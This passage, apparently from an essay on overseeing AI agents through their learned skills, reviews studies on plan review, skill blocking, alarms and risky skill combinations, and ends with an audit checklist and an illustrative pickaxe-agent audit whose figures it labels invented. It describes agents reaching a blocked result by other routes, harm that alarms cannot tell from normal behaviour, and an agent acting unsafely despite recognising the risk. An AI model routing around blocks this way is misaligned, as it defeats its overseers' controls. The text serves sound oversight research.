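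Reviewing finished work isn't reliable either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect but passed the checks that came with the task. People fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The study measured error detection directly, but in code rather than plans. Plans can't be run, so reviewers have even less evidence to judge them by.

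### Blocking or editing a skill

Blocking a skill depends mainly on control, because without it the agent may do the same thing another way after an operator disables the skill. Blocking also needs consistency, so that it stops the same behaviour every time, and reuse, since blocking a skill that the agent doesn't need changes nothing.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) shows how inspection can lead to a successful repair. Its agents play Atari games using only concepts that people can read, such as the distance between two objects, and a decision tree turns these into actions. In Pong, the tree showed that the agent positioned its paddle based on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. This worked because the opponent's program follows the ball, so the two positions were almost perfectly correlated.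 When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agent played no better than random. They then removed the opponent from the agent's concepts, and the revised agent could play both versions of the game.

An ordinary neural network had the same fault, but heat maps of what influenced it highlighted the ball and both paddles, so its play looked sensible. But people defined the concepts in advance, the game supplied the exact position of every object, and the researchers made the corrections themselves. The concepts also describe relations between objects rather than skills. The experiment shows what an expert can do with readable units, but it doesn't show that a discovery method will find them.

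### Raising an alarm

An alarm needs consistency and prediction to define normal behaviour for each skill. It needs boundaries so that an ordinary change of skill doesn't set it off. It also needs a way to detect when no known skill fits, which none of the five criteria provides. When SkillTree learns its skills, it assigns every stretch of behaviour to the nearest code, however far away that is. An alarm based on the code alone would therefore treat unfamiliar behaviour as a known skill. The auditor would also have to record the distance to the code and set a limit on it.

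Poor behaviour can also disrupt the labels. Zhang and colleagues report that their clusters become chaotic when an agent's policy is far from optimal, which is when a supervisor would most want an alarm. But the agent that paced up and down a ledge in Ninja stayed in a known cluster throughout. Watching a single run is also a weak basis for an alarm, because none of the four signals Hu and colleagues tried reliably showed whether an answer depended on a skill.

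A reliable alarm would still be valuable because people look harder after a warning. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the extra attention seems to fade quickly.

### The argument for skills as handles

The hope that people can oversee an agent through its skills rests on four premises:

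1. The agent has few enough skills for a person to inspect.
2. Each skill keeps its meaning.
3. Acting on a skill changes the agent's behaviour as its name suggests.
4. The skills cover the behaviour that matters.

SkillTree's 16 skills satisfy the first premise. But a kitchen run can contain 28 choices of skill, which allows 16²⁸ sequences, or about 5 × 10³³, so even a short list of skills can produce complex behaviour. Language agents can also draw on far more skills. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected skills from two public platforms and had 37,596 left after removing duplicates and little-used ones. An agent may not need them all, and in the SEAR experiments a tenth of the skills accounted for around half of all uses, so it makes sense to inspect the common skills first. But the rare ones may be the most dangerous,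 so a supervisor should remove any that nobody has inspected.

The second premise fails if the same skill leads to different behaviour in different systems. Cheng and colleagues tested identical skills in nine combinations of language model and agent program. On 32 of 87 tasks, the skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Agents may also skip instructions, adapt them or add steps. A supervisor can reduce this variation by keeping the same model, program and version of the skill, and testing again whenever one of them changes. This doesn't help when a skill's effect depends on the situation, as with a kitchen skill that can complete several jobs.

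Agents can often manage without a particular skill, which undermines the third premise. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents libraries containing the skill intended for each task along with unrelated or similar ones. As the libraries grew from 5 to 100 skills, the intended skill fell from 29.6% to 3.3% of the skills the agents used, yet success on the tasks remained stable. The researchers didn't block any skills, but their result suggests that blocking the intended one would often achieve little. The best reply is that some units do give control, as the internal controllers of Kobayashi and colleagues did, and that an auditor can find them by experiment. When an agent can reach the same result in several ways, the supervisor can block something they all require, such as access to a file.

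The fourth premise is in tension with the first. "Collect wood" is the same skill in an ordinary forest and in a protected grove, and "send a message" is the same skill whoever receives it. These names leave out the details that make an action harmful. A supervisor could split the first skill into "collect ordinary wood" and "collect protected wood", or read the inputs to every call. Either change improves coverage but gives people more to inspect.

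### When every skill looks safe

Approving skills one at a time can't catch risks that arise only when an agent combines them. A skill that reads private files and a skill that posts to a public page may each be harmless, but an agent with both could publish the files. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) looked for risky combinations among 651 skills that had each passed an individual inspection. Software flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs, and in a reviewed sample, about one in five of the flagged risks was real.

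A single harmless skill can also lead to harm. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), researchers gave agents harmful requests with and without useful, correctly described skills. Of 151 runs that were safe without a skill, 50 became unsafe with one. In one example, an agent put a mobile phone in a microwave and turned it on, although it had recognised the risk. This count leaves out runs that were already unsafe without a skill, so it doesn't show whether skills make agents less safe overall. *When Safe Skills Collide* found that agents complied with requests most often with no skills installed.

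Most skill-related failures are less dramatic. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, compared runs of the same task by the same agent and looked for cases where it failed with one skill but succeeded with another or with none. They confirmed 125 such failures:

- In 86, the agent made a mistake in carrying out the task, although the skill was relevant.
- In 24, it put the result in the wrong place.
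- In 13, the skill led it to work in a software environment that didn't match the one used for testing.
- In 2, the skill didn't apply to the task.

One task required net exports as a percentage of GDP. The agent divided net exports by GDP but didn't multiply by 100, so every value was 100 times too small. In another task, users had to be able to change certain settings. The skill's example included some of them but not the model settings, and the agent also left those out. A supervisor who read only the skills' names would have had no reason to object.

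The figure of 2 partly reflects the study's design. The researchers offered agents only skills whose descriptions resembled those of the skills supplied with the benchmark, and agents could decline to load them. The causes of failure also depended on what the skill was compared with. Mistakes in carrying out the task accounted for 17 of the 38 failures where the agent had succeeded without any skill, and 69 of the 87 where it had succeeded with a different skill. Even so, people would catch very few failures in either group by checking names.

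### A checklist for the auditor

1. Write down the decision a person has to make and the harm they have to prevent.
2. List every skill the agent can call, and decide how finely to divide its behaviour before seeing any scores.
3. Check on new runs that each skill keeps its meaning, and repeat the check after any change to the agent.
4. Run each skill in many situations and read its code if it has any.
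5. Ask people to predict behaviour and find planted faults. Give a comparison group the same information without the skill names.
6. Block and edit skills, singly and in combination, and look for other routes to the same result.
7. Test the alarm on unfamiliar behaviour and on harm that looks like normal behaviour.
8. Make a separate decision for each use.

### An audit of the pickaxe agent

Suppose the pickaxe agent has six skills discovered from recordings and can also use primitive actions. Its supervisor wants all five uses and has one rule, that the agent must not cut down trees in a protected grove. The figures below are invented to illustrate the method.

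| Use | Test | Illustrative result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | Compare skill labels with human labels on 200 new runs | Average IoU of 77% with per-run matching and 74% with global matching | Use for summaries of what happened, but not for reasons |
| Predict | Pause runs and ask 40 people what the agent will collect or make next | 81% correct with skill names, 58% without | Use for the next result, but not for the route |
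| Approve | Ask people to review 40 plans, including ten with steps in the wrong order and ten that will lead to felling in the grove | People catch nine of the ordering faults and one of the grove faults | Use to check the order of steps, but not to enforce the rule |
| Block | Disable "collect wood" near the grove for 100 runs | Runs in which a protected tree falls drop from 40 to 18 | Do not use to enforce the rule |
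| Alarm | Set the alarm to flag 5% of ordinary runs, then try 20 runs of unfamiliar behaviour and 20 of felling in the grove | It flags 17 unfamiliar runs and one grove run | Use for unfamiliar behaviour only |

The alarm flags runs in which the agent fells trees in the grove no more often than ordinary runs, because cutting down a protected tree looks just like collecting wood anywhere else. The plans have a similar weakness, since "collect wood" doesn't specify which trees the agent will use.

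The auditor then examines the 18 runs in which blocking failed. In some, the agent broke trees that stood in its way during "mine stone", and in the others it felled them with primitive actions. In all 18, the agent used the game's single command for breaking whatever is in front of it, so the supervisor should apply the rule to that command by having the game reject it when the agent faces a protected tree. In another 100 runs with this change, no protected trees fall.
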